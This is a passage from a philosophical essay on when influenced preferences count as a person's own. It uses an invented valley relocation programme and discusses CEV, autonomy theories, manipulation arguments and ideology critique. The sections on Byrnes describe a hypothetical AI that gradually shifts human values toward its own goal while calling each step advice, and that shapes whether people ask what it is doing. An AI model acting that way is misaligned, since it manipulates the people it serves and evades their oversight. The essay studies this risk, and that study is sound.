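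A designer who can't find one correct procedure could run many and trust only the conclusions they share. The designer would vary the order of the reports, the teachers, the wording and the people in the discussion from run to run. If a resident favoured moving in half of the runs and staying in the other half, her verdict would depend more on the order than on her. The order could hardly explain her verdict if she favoured moving in almost all of them.

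CEV includes something similar. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where an extrapolated wish is unpredictable. For example, Fred might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out today. "Muddle" measures self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want the banana once he had it, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now, as in the example of Americans in 1800. Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better.

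When spread and muddle make the system too chaotic, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down in a controlled way. When people's futures depend on decisions they haven't yet made, it leaves their options open. In the example of the two reports, it would leave the resident where she is.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no'". It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and as the extrapolation moves further from our present selves, its recommendations would lose weight faster than its warnings. He imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the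 cheesecakes that exist.

This is a good precaution against manipulation that succeeds in only some of the runs. If a quarter of the runs ended with the residents bitterly regretting the move, the AI could refuse to carry it out even though most of the runs approved. But if the river is about to destroy the valley, waiting for agreement could be the worst choice. Someone could also try to engineer an objection, which would need less support than a proposal. For example, residents who had learned to find farm life unbearable would object to any plan for staying.

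A deeper problem is that successful engineering makes preferences look better by all three measures. Before the programme, a resident might have had conflicting wishes that were hard to predict. Ten years later she wants the town consistently, so there is little muddle. She wants it in nearly every run of the extrapolation, so there is little spread. She would readily agree with the result if someone explained it to her, so the distance is short.

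Varying the order doesn't help if every run uses the same slanted collection of reports. When each report moves the resident halfway to its target, the last one always determines which side she ends up on, because the weights of all the others add up to less than a half. The share of orders that leave her in favour of moving therefore equals the share of reports that favour it. If 10 of the 11 reports favour moving, she will end up in favour in about 91 per cent of the orders, and an observer who required 90 per cent agreement would accept the result.

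More generally, let r be the attitude that a resident would reach through free reflection. Suppose that each run produces r plus a bias b that all the runs share, plus a random error that differs from run to run, averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. If the random errors are independent, then for the average of n runs

Expected squared error = b² + s²/n

With a shared bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the expected squared error is 0.45 for a single run and about 0.094 for the average of 100 runs. The bias accounts for 0.09 of the error in both cases, and adding more runs would not reduce it.

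The runs might share a bias. They may all start from residents who have already been through the programme, or all apply the same rule about which arguments count. They also depend on the same simulation. If its designers assume that farmers are lonely, every simulated resident who stays in the valley will be lonely, and she will report this as something she learned from experience.

Using different sources and designers should reduce this problem, and disagreement between their results would be informative. But a manipulative argument that persuaded everyone who heard it, whatever they had heard before, would produce the same result in every run that included it. So would an argument that everyone accepted because it was correct. Comparing runs can expose influences that depend on luck or timing, but it can't distinguish these two kinds of argument.

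### Whether there is a reason to idealise

The formula for the error assumed that the runs have a correct result. David Enoch argues in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that people who base value on desires are not entitled to assume this. In Sobel's account of the argument, it makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on the watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and checking the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is hard to see why she should improve them before relying on them.

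Enoch thinks this leaves such theorists with a dilemma. Actual desires are the natural choice for them, but these give wrong answers too often. Idealised desires give better answers, but the obvious reason for idealising is that it helps people to detect a good that was already there, which these theorists deny. Choosing conditions because they lead to the verdicts one already wanted is ad hoc. (Enoch makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.)

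His challenge also applies to the ban on manipulation. Someone who says that honours and jobs distort the residents' approval seems to be comparing that approval with something else. If only what the residents approve of is good for them, the authority can reply that it has changed what is good for them.

Sobel replies that information has a purpose that doesn't depend on any prior standard of value. Someone who wants a thing because of a false idea about it wants it only "as it is falsely imagined to be". A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would make them miserable. Learning these ordinary facts about the marriage shows her what she is choosing, so her informed desire is more truly a desire for that marriage. Sobel also denies that actual desires have a special claim. A person who has never tasted pineapple may not want any,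 but it could still be good for her if she would love it.

He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. They don't need to know which flavour should win, and can even run the test without anyone involved knowing which flavour is which. This seems a fair answer to the charge that idealisers always rig the procedure. It also suggests a safeguard against manipulation, since an authority would find it harder to steer the results if it had to set the procedure before anyone knew them.

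Sobel's reason for idealising supports giving the residents accurate information. It explains what is wrong with slanted news, because a reader who thinks the town never floods wants a town that doesn't exist, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with engineered shame. If a resident of year ten had a perfect forecast of life on the farm, it would include how ashamed she would feel there. Her desire to leave would then be a response to the farm as she would really experience it, so discounting that desire requires an objection to how she came to feel ashamed.

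### Choosing which processes to trust

Some philosophers who find idealised preferences attractive think the remaining problems are circularity and indeterminacy. Circularity arises when a person's idealised attitudes determine how to idealise her. The indeterminacy is that many procedures seem equally good and may lead the same person to different values, depending on which books she reads, whom she meets and how she resolves conflicts between her principles and her feelings. The paperclip-making machines in philosophers' examples have a single built-in goal, so anyone could give such a machine more knowledge and check that its goal had stayed the same. People can't be checked this way because they have no such goal, only a confused mix of wishes and habits that reflection is supposed to turn into settled values.

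One response is to tolerate much of this indeterminacy, since "bald" is a vague word and yet some people are clearly bald. Suppose every halfway plausible procedure produces its own version of a resident. If these versions disagree about the town but all reject a plan that would leave her without a doctor, she has good reason to reject it too. This fits Yudkowsky's greater trust in warnings, because different advisers can agree that something would be terrible without agreeing about what would be best.

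She can treat her possible future selves as advisers and decide how far to listen to each. She might trust a version of herself who has travelled and read widely, but give less weight to one who has rebuilt her own mind and can't explain what she now cares about. Where the advisers disagree, no further fact about what she would want determines which one she should follow. These philosophers conclude that she must partly choose which processes to trust, and that by choosing she helps to create her values instead of discovering them. Even if all the advisers agreed, she could still refuse to become like them.

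This seems right as an account of what a reflective person faces. But it gives up part of what attracted AI designers to idealised preferences. They hoped a machine could work out what people would want without anyone choosing the values that guide the calculation. It also brings back the problem of the starting point, because a resident of year ten can choose as carefully as her younger self and still choose the authority's classes.

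Yudkowsky's advice about human beings is much more cautious than his proposal for an AI. He thinks that someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such predictions and too eager to interfere for others' good. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final. In year zero, this rule would have stopped the authority from claiming to act on behalf of residents who had heard its case and rejected it. By year ten, 900 residents would readily agree, so the rule would no longer prevent the authority from claiming to act for them.

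## Judging a preference by how it was formed

A resident's past includes ten years of slanted news, honours and jobs, even if nothing she says now reveals them. Many philosophers would look to that past to decide whether her preference for the town is really hers. Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, calls it a common view that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history. Such requirements, known as historical conditions, developed largely in response to a theory that ignored the past.

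### Endorsing one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one hates the craving and struggles against it, while the other is glad of it and would try to restore it if it weakened. Each has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a wish about which of his desires should move him to act. The willing addict's craving is his own in a way that the unwilling addict's is not, because he wants to be moved by it.

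This explains what is wrong with the shame of a resident who blushes at the word "farmer" and wishes she didn't. But suppose the classes also taught her that such shame is a sign of good sense. She now wants to leave the farm and wants to be someone who wants to leave it, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that moving to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced them too. A manipulator doesn't need to work on each level separately, because a resident who has learned to be grateful for whatever the classes did to her will endorse her desires at any level.

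In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt accepted that if a person identifies with the desires behind her actions, what caused her to do so makes no difference to her responsibility. His reason was that everyone's character comes from circumstances they did not choose. But an observer can't use a theory that ignores causes to tell whether the authority engineered a resident's endorsement.

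### Adding a history

Gerald Dworkin's work on autonomy added a condition he called procedural independence. A person's endorsement of her desires counts only if nobody has used hypnosis, manipulation, coercive persuasion or similar means to influence how she reflects on them. Dworkin recognised that this requires a way to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. A list of examples doesn't provide one. It rules out the endorsement of a resident whom the authority hypnotised, and it accepts that of a child whose parents taught her to be kind by explaining how other children feel. But someone still has to decide whether slanted news belongs on the list, and an observer who already knew how to decide that would hardly need the condition.

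John Christman tried to let the person herself judge how her preferences were formed. Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, explains that Christman built on the theories of Frankfurt and Dworkin by also considering how a person acquires her beliefs and desires. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a reply first published in 1993, sets out Christman's 1991 conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman later replaced resistance with alienation. In his 2009 version, the person imagines reflecting on how she came to have a characteristic,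 and the characteristic fails the test if she would feel and judge that it has no acceptable place in the story of her life.

Suppose that in year two an official tells a resident exactly what the programme is for and how it works. She would probably be furious, and might come to see her growing fondness for the town as something the authority had planted in her. Both versions give the right answer here. They also seem right about a woman whose parents praised her for sharing and read her stories about generous animals. She may later find their methods a little transparent, but she is unlikely to disown her kindness.

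She might react differently if she learned that her parents had wanted a kind daughter so that she would look after them when they were old. For a time she might feel alienated from her kindness, though it is as good a trait as before. Such alienation may reflect her feelings about her parents more than any fault in the preference.

People can also fail to resist an influence for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits. Christman discusses a woman who has joined a cult and two weeks later mindlessly repeats its creed. Her acceptance of its methods doesn't count, because indoctrination has damaged her ability to reflect. Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, changes the example so that the woman, Linda, knows before she joins that the cult will use social pressure and sleep deprivation to make her a believer. She agrees to this because her daughter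 needs an operation and the cult provides free healthcare to its members' families. Linda is rational, informed and not deceiving herself, so her lack of resistance meets Christman's 1991 conditions. But she accepted the methods for her daughter's sake, which does nothing to make the beliefs she acquires her own.

### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known case, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers whose minds end up alike in the relevant respects. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. He has psychologists find out which values motivate Ann, then has brainwashers give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann,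 enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it.

A test based only on their present minds cannot distinguish the two women, yet most readers think that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not. Mele's explanation is that Beth acquired her values in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess a value and decide whether to keep it. On his account, an attitude is not autonomous if it was acquired in this way and the person is practically unable to shed it. This does not apply if the person arranged the bypassing herself, as when a smoker pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust him, or if she had other attitudes that supported the new one and were not installed in the same way.

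The condition explains what the dean did wrong, but it rules out less of the valley programme. Like a ban on bypassing reason, it allows the slanted news, because readers use their capacities. The classes that made a resident ashamed of farming may have bypassed her capacities, but if she could get over the shame with two years' effort, she is not practically unable to shed it. She may also have always cared what her neighbours thought of her, and that concern would support an attitude that brings their respect. An authority could therefore satisfy the condition by using milder methods and building on what people already cared about.

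Young children raise a different difficulty. A four-year-old has few capacities for assessing values, so her parents can hardly bypass them, whether they teach her to be kind or to despise outsiders. A condition designed for adults like Beth can't distinguish these upbringings, except perhaps by whether each leaves the child able to reconsider her values when she is older.

### Immunity to disclosure

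If a test relies on how a person reacts to learning her history, an influencer has a reason to shape that reaction in advance. The authority could describe the programme accurately in its own classes. Teachers might explain that all education is selective, that the town needed champions because farmers are stubborn, and that the officials acted out of love. By year ten, a resident would already know how her preference was formed, so hearing the full account would not make her feel alienated from it.

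Christman could reply that the classes distorted her reflection. But the authority only had to teach her to approve of such classes, which it could have done without making her tired, frightened or confused.

The philosopher Christopher Cowley (2005) proposed a related standard, under which a person must be able to follow her own moral change. For instance, a meat-eater who visits a slaughterhouse may afterwards remember how he used to see animals, know that the visit changed him, and judge his old view mistaken. Kelters objects that someone can follow a troubling change just as well as a good one, and that knowing the details of a wrong does not usually make it less wrong. The immunised resident, for example, could give a complete account of how the authority changed her.

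An observer might test for immunity by telling people about the programme after they had been in it for different lengths of time. If most newcomers were outraged and hardly any ten-year veterans were, something in the programme had changed how people respond to disclosure. This would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, because the veterans might also have discovered that the town suited them and lost interest in an old grievance.

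### People without a past

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate has no history, so if a preference counts only when the person formed it in an acceptable way, none of the duplicate's preferences count, including his wish not to have his arm broken. That conclusion is hard to believe. A rule that excludes only preferences produced by certain kinds of interference avoids it, since nobody interfered with the duplicate.

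Michael McKenna's case of Suzie Instant makes the exclusion harder to apply. A god creates Suzie as an adult, with a full set of values and false memories of growing up. The god chose her values, as the dean chose Beth's, but Suzie had no earlier values to erase and no capacities to bypass. If her preferences seem to have a better claim than Beth's, then part of the objection to Beth's treatment must concern what the dean took from her. Someone could hold that the dean gravely wronged the earlier Beth and still accept that the present Beth's love of philosophy is as much her own as Suzie's values are Suzie's.

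The same question arises about ordinary people if we trace their values back far enough. A resident could check her present standards against the ones she had at fifteen, and those against the ones she had at eight, but eventually she would reach infancy, when she had none. A historical condition therefore can't require that a person accept each of her values on the basis of others she had already acquired acceptably. It has to allow some values she never chose and rule out only some ways of acquiring them. Her own judgement can't settle which ways to rule out, for the same reason that her approval of the classes couldn't show that they were a good way to reflect.

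### Steering one's own change

Another criterion, from recent work on AI and changing human values, is how far people determine the process of change themselves. In one example, Daniel doesn't much appreciate jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, after joining a cult that uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members venerate it. Daniel's change looks legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, and the difference can't lie in whether jazz is worth loving.

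On this account, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the better she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have gone home at any point. He also began with what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of a value he could not yet fully appreciate. Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommendation system keeps offering videos about it, is an intermediate case. Finley wasn't looking for a new interest, and the system may exploit compulsive habits, but nobody subjected Finley to anything like the cult's methods.

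Many valley residents were in Finley's position or a worse one. A resident could stop reading the reports, but she had no balanced news service to turn to, and if she left the classes she might lose her chance of a good job. She also didn't know where the programme was taking her, so it was difficult to change course. This criterion explains what is wrong with slanted news better than Mele's condition does, because someone can use her reasoning at every step and still have little control over where it leads.

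It is less convincing about upbringing. A child who learns to be kind doesn't begin with an inkling of the value of kindness, and she can't choose her parents. Her control grows as she gets older, so one could judge her upbringing by how much freedom it eventually gives her. That seems sensible, but it tests what she can do about the trait now rather than how she acquired it.

A reader objected that some illegitimate changes may still be acceptable. Crossing a rope bridge may be worthwhile even if stopping halfway would be dangerous, and a valuable change might likewise be impossible to interrupt. If both the present person and her idealised self would endorse the change, being unable to turn back seems a minor drawback. The criterion's defender replied that she may not have a single idealised self, and that nobody knows what such a self would accept. The criterion would forbid pressing a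 button that made everyone peaceful, and its defender accepted this loss because abandoning legitimacy risked much worse outcomes. This caution makes sense for a button that affects everybody, but it is harder to justify for an adult who asks a clinic for an irreversible treatment, since she exercised control when she decided to start.

### Changing in response to reasons

Kelters considers two people who want to give a fifth of their income to charity but are disposed to give only a tenth. Annie watches news reports about suffering people until she finds herself giving more. Bernard gets the same result by listening to stirring but empty speeches. They have the same ideals, choose their methods freely and end up with the same dispositions, yet Bernard's method seems worse. Kelters thinks this is because the reports showed Annie reasons to give, whereas the speeches moved Bernard without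 showing him any.

Some influences change a person's moral dispositions by presenting reasons for the new disposition. Kelters concludes that working this way always counts in an influence's favour and working in some other way always counts against it, and calls this the rationalizability requirement. Emotion is acceptable if it connects a person with reasons, so a novel about slavery can properly inspire its readers if it shows what slavery was really like. A cosmic ray that happened to rewire someone's brain and make her help a slave escape would not meet the requirement, though everyone should be glad that she helped. Other considerations can outweigh the requirement, and it matters more when an influence affects more people or more important dispositions.

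The requirement concerns moral dispositions, but it is easy to extend to the valley. An honour for praising the town gives a resident a reason to praise it, but no reason to prefer living there. If the honours changed her preference, they did so without showing her what was good about the town. The news service meets the requirement much better, because a flood really is a reason to leave. Kelters accepts that influence can work in the right way and still have a bad outcome. For example, Annie could make herself hate an ethnic group by watching only true stories about crimes its members had committed. On this view, an objection to the news service would have to rest on its results, or on a separate duty not to select reasons for other people. Kelters also says that the requirement doesn't apply to young children, who can't yet connect reasons with their dispositions, so it can't be used to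 judge the child's learned kindness until she is old enough to see why kindness matters.

### From manipulation to ordinary causes

All these tests assume that some histories are acceptable and others are not. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), challenges that assumption. In each case a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He acts without compulsion, endorses the desire he acts on, and can respond to reasons, which many philosophers consider sufficient for moral responsibility.

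- In the first case, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning directly, by radio, and make it selfish from moment to moment.
- In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly in most situations, and leave him alone after that.
- In the third, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- In the fourth, nobody set out to make him selfish. He grew up in the ordinary way in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

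Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists control him by radio. He then argues that no difference between each case and the next could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. It doesn't seem to matter whether the scientists act now or acted decades ago, or whether a machine or strict training shaped him. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases because factors beyond his control determined what he did. If Pereboom is right, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible in the sense needed to deserve blame.

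Pereboom's conclusion is about responsibility, but a similar argument applies to preferences. We can compare four residents. A machine causes the first to want the town. The authority programmed the second at birth and taught the third at school. The fourth simply grew up near a busy road and came to like the sound of traffic. None of them chose what shaped her. If the machine's influence is a reason to discount the first resident's preference, and the differences between each case and the next don't matter, we should discount all four preferences, and an extrapolation would have nothing to start from.

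### Byrnes on counsel and manipulation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reaches a sceptical conclusion by explaining where the idea of manipulation comes from. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people intuitively picture a self whose desires have no causes. They regard an action as someone's own if they can trace it back to this self, and as the result of manipulation if they trace it to somebody else. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the press to Bob's will and see Ahmed as his instrument.

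But every desire has causes. Hunger depends on hormones, and people's deepest values depend on their biology and surroundings. The better an observer can predict how someone will respond to each remark, the less sense it makes to ask whether their decision really began with them. Byrnes worries that a very capable AI would come to see people this way, and that the idea of manipulation would then no longer restrain it.

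Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. Skilled persuaders take advantage of this by calling what they do inspiration or leadership. An AI that had its own goal but also aimed not to manipulate people might gradually shift their norms towards that goal while classifying every step as helpful advice. The valley authority could do the same, and its officials might sincerely believe they were only giving advice.

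Byrnes says that we should ideally judge in advance whether an influence is good, because a brainwashed person will by definition be happy afterwards to have been brainwashed. This removes the authority's easiest defence, that the person now approves. But judging in advance is not enough by itself. Linda also accepted the cult's methods in advance, and Sharon, the painter with depression, did not want a treatment that would plausibly have been good for her.

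A preference could instead be judged by whether the influencer was aiming at a particular result. Under this test, an adviser should supply information without trying to steer the other person towards any particular desire. Byrnes finds this promising as an account of people's intuitions but thinks it would make an AI useless as a teacher. A teacher explaining a difficult and surprising truth has to notice where the student is confused and try different approaches until she understands. Because beliefs and desires are entangled, trying to change the student's beliefs often means trying to change what she wants.

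### How observers trace responsibility

People appear to take an influencer's aims into account even when those aims don't change the situation the influenced person faces. In Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* (2015), participants read about workers who raid a village during a food shortage, stealing food and killing people. The government had destroyed food stores, in one version to provoke the attack and in another by accident. The workers never learn what the government intended. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed.

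A later experiment kept the government's plan the same and changed only whether the workers attacked the village the government had in mind or a different one. Another used four different stories. The table shows the average blame assigned to the people who committed the act, and higher numbers mean more blame.

| Experiment | Participants | Act matched the third party's plan | Act did not match |
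|---|---|---|---|
| Planned or accidental shortage | 78 | 4.35 | 5.32 |
| Intended village or another one | 334 | 3.89 | 4.27 |
| Four different stories | 300 | 4.20 | 5.15 |

Participants blamed the workers less when the workers did what the government had planned. In the experiment with two villages, they blamed the government almost equally in both versions (6.05 and 6.01), so they had not simply moved the blame to the government. With the four stories, they agreed much more strongly that the third party made the person act when it had planned the act (5.27 against 3.51), but their ratings of how far the situation itself caused the act did not differ significantly. Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see the manipulated person as controlled from a distance.

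These results fit Byrnes's description of how people trace an action back to somebody's will. But they concern how American internet users assigned blame in short stories about violence, so they don't show how people would judge a preference for living in a town. They also don't show that the participants were mistaken. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen (2004) argued that a manipulator's intentions are irrelevant to the responsibility of someone who faces the same situation either way, but an accident and a plan differ in what would have happened otherwise. If the workers had stayed at home, a determined government might have tried something else to provoke them, whereas an accidental shortage would have led to no further provocation.

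### Replies to the sceptics

Compatibilists, who believe that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do, have answered Pereboom in two main ways. Some look for a difference between the cases. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) argue that the neuroscientists are the source of Plum's act because it depends so reliably on what they intend. If circumstances changed, they would adjust their methods and Plum would still kill. When Plum grows up in the ordinary way, no one controls him like this, so his own reasoning best explains what he does.

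McKenna (2008) instead questions Pereboom's starting judgement, that Plum is not responsible when scientists control him by radio. If it is not obvious that an ordinary man in a deterministic world lacks responsibility, and no step between the cases makes a difference, then it is not obvious that Plum lacks it either. This may be a good defence of responsibility, but it helps little with the valley. An observer who applied the same reasoning to preferences would have to say that a desire installed by a machine might be as good a guide to what a resident wants as any other. That is close to Frankfurt's position, which gave no grounds for objecting to the authority's programme.

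It is more useful here to look for a difference in what preferences depend on, which can exist even if every preference has causes. A working calculator and a broken one both obey the laws of physics, but only the working one gives answers that depend on the sum. In the earlier example, 450 residents would approve of moving after ten years of balanced news. Suppose, again with invented figures, that only 250 would approve if the valley never flooded. Under the authority's programme 900 approve, and 880 still would without floods, because the news service would report landslides and distant hospitals instead. The floods make a difference of 200 approvals with balanced news and 20 under the programme. The programme's remaining approvals depend mainly on what the authority wants.

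Someone judging a preference needs to know both what it responds to now and what was done to produce it. The child's kindness also depended on what her parents wanted, because different parents might have raised a cruel child. But her kindness now responds to other people, which counts in its favour. She would stop helping a neighbour if she saw that her help humiliated him. Even if Beth's new values respond to reasons just as well as Ann's, the objection to how she got them remains.

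In the comments on Byrnes's post, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that a precise idea of non-manipulation probably exists, even if nobody has found it. He suggests that a general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones and giving each to a part of itself. A part could often do its own job better by taking over the others and putting them to work on it. If the parts did this regularly, the whole system could not carry out complicated plans. Since Wentworth expects powerful AI to be possible, he infers that it must have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and he guesses that different systems would arrive at much the same method. He calls the argument frustratingly non-constructive because it doesn't show what the solution is.

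Byrnes replies that human minds don't consist of separate parts in this sense. Someone drying a sweater for an evening out keeps the evening in mind, so she doesn't shrink the sweater just to get it dry. Wentworth answers that people often do get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Even if Wentworth is right about AI, his argument covers parts that already have definite jobs, and protecting a definite goal is fairly simple. People, by contrast, are still working out what they want. In the main post, Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that wants only paperclips. It would resist changes to its goal, but it would never have to work out, as people do, which changes are growth.

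### Using a vague line

Several other readers thought Byrnes had asked for too much precision. One pointed out that deception can be described without mentioning free will, as giving someone false or partial information so that she acts on mistaken beliefs and serves the deceiver's ends. Byrnes agreed that a confused everyday idea can overlap with a well-defined one. He guesses only that manipulation has no definition exact enough to be useful in designing an AI. Even if he is right, there could still be plenty of clear cases of manipulation.

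Pereboom's small steps don't remove the clear cases either, just as some people are clearly bald even though "bald" is vague. A resident who weighed both sides and a resident hypnotised by the authority can differ in ways that matter, even if a long series of residents connects them and nobody can say where the difference begins. Courts deal with such series by choosing a point, such as an age at which people may sign contracts, and accepting that it is somewhat arbitrary.

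A vague line works less well against someone who is searching for ways around it. In the same discussion, one reader proposed telling an AI not to do anything that people would themselves consider manipulative, and to report borderline methods. Another imagined an AI that wanted a future full of pink ponies. It might choose the methods that best promoted ponies without ever seeming manipulative to the person, though people who considered the whole plan beforehand would expect the result to be severely manipulative. The first reader answered that an honest AI would have to admit what it was doing when asked, and that someone who could still be talked into wanting ponies might really like them. That answer depends on the person asking the right question, and the AI might influence whether she asks it.

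The valley authority could exploit vagueness in the same way by dividing its programme into many small acts. A single favourable report about the town is ordinary journalism, and honouring one loyal resident is ordinary politics, so an observer who judged each act separately might find nothing to exclude. The test therefore has to apply to the whole programme, including the authority's readiness to replace any method that stopped working.

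## When a whole population's approval has been shaped

To judge the programme as a whole, we also have to consider the 900 approvals together. One resident's approval bears mainly on what is good for her, but when 900 approve, the authority can claim a right to move all 1,000, including the 100 who object. The residents also influence one another, so the authority doesn't have to reach each of them. A farmer who never reads the news service may come to approve because her neighbours do, even though none of them tried to manipulate her.

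### The critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, considers societies in which people with little power accept that others should rule them. He wants a way of criticising such a society that doesn't simply apply the critic's own values to it. He starts from the idea that coercion alone cannot make power legitimate, and adds that some ways of producing beliefs are themselves coercive. The test he builds on this, which he later called the critical theory principle, applies when four conditions hold:

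- One group has an advantage over another, especially in power.
- Some story supposedly justifies this.
- The advantaged group at least professes the story, and the disadvantaged group generally accepts it.
- The power of the advantaged group is the basic cause of that acceptance.

Their acceptance then does not make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. People can "generally accept" the story while grumbling about it, as long as most of them mostly accept it and raise their children to accept it too.

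The principle is easiest to apply to novels such as *Brave New World* and *1984*, where rulers deliberately control beliefs with conditioning, propaganda and drugs. Williams is more interested in societies where the powerful believe the story too and nobody set out to manipulate anyone. The fourth condition is hard to establish in such societies. Critics often observe that an arrangement benefits the powerful and infer that it exists in order to benefit them, but Williams thinks the inference needs further argument. In the valley, by contrast, an observer could find the cause in the authority's plans.

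For Williams, whether a hierarchy is unjust depends on how people came to believe the story that justifies it, and not just on whether the story is false. If everyone in a religious hierarchy sincerely believes the religion behind it, a critic can reject the religion without concluding that anyone is treating anyone else unjustly. One objection is that Williams commits the genetic fallacy, since the merits of a justification seem separate from what causes people to believe it.

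Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, sets out Williams's answer. Williams imagines disadvantaged people questioning their own beliefs. They believe their instructors, who told them that the system is just, because the system gives those instructors authority. They then ask whether they can assess the instructors independently. If a person discovers that she accepts a claim solely because somebody's power made her accept it, Williams thinks she has no reason to go on accepting it. The claim may still be true, but she has learned that she had no grounds for it. The word "solely" matters because people can check some of what they are taught. A resident who first heard about the floods in class can go to the river and look.

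Raymond Geuss described a related test in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), his study of the Frankfurt School of social theorists. A belief is "reflectively unacceptable" if people would give it up on learning how they had acquired it. This resembles Christman's test for one person's preferences, and an authority can defeat both by teaching people in advance not to mind how they acquired their views. Williams's question is harder to defeat. A resident who learned in class to admire the classes may keep her views when she hears how the authority planned the lessons, but she still can't give a reason for trusting her teachers that she didn't learn from them.

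### What people would have accepted otherwise

The principle seems to require knowing what people would have accepted if nobody had held power over them. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, argues that this question often has no clear answer. If the state indoctrinated a woman as a child, there are possible histories without the indoctrination in which she rejects the state, and others in which she still accepts it. Newey doubts that likeness to the real history is precise enough to determine which of these to use. Asking what a reasonable and informed person would accept doesn't help either, because people who disagree about the state will also disagree about who is reasonable.

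The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tried to answer the question by proposing that a sound belief is one people could have accepted in a discussion free of improper power. Williams questions the idea of a discussion that reaches a result without any power, since persuading someone is also a way of exercising power over her.

The question is easier to answer for a population than for one person. Nobody can observe how a particular resident would have lived without the programme, but an observer might find a similar valley nearby with balanced news and no honours. If 450 of its 1,000 adults approve of moving, the programme probably accounts for about half of the 900 approvals in the first valley, though the comparison doesn't show which approvals those are.

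This does not fully answer Newey. The second valley has its own schools and landlords, and the observer has to decide that their influence is acceptable before using that valley as a standard. The town's builders might also have run a similar programme if the authority had not. In that case, 900 residents would have approved either way, and the authority's power would appear to have made no difference in a strict comparison. The observer therefore needs to compare the valley with one where nobody ran such a programme.

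### Judges in their own case

In *Ideology Critique without Morality*, Aytac and Rossi (2022) explain what is wrong with power that justifies itself without claiming that it is unfair. They imagine a patriarchal society where people believe that "father has everyone's best interests at heart" because fathers taught them to. The fathers are judges in their own case, like an author reviewing her own paper. A journal editor would be reckless to rely on that review, even if the author understands the paper better than anyone else.

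Aytac and Rossi draw on research into politically motivated reasoning, the tendency to assess evidence in whatever way suits one's group. People with little power reason like this too, but powerful people can spread their biased beliefs and protect them from challenge, until even those at the bottom repeat them. Aytac and Rossi would therefore discount a belief if a hierarchy of power explains why it is common and its survival helps preserve the social order that depends on that hierarchy, even if nobody planned this.

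In the valley, the belief that the officials know best meets both conditions. A liking for town life fits the second less well, because wanting to live near shops doesn't support anyone's power. That liking would fit if the authority's position depended on emptying the valley, for instance because it had promised the land to its allies. So the test may be more useful for assessing the authority's claim to public support than for finding out where residents would be better off.

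*Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi 2024) applies the idea to measures of public support. Political scientists often judge a democracy by how closely its policies match public opinion, but rulers can produce a match by teaching people to share their values. Rossi proposes to filter measured support by examining how people acquired the beliefs behind it. Researchers can trace the history of an official story, and they can check the story against the evidence and treat errors as a warning about that history. The stories about ethnic origins that supported apartheid in South Africa, for example, fail this check when historians and ethnographers examine them.

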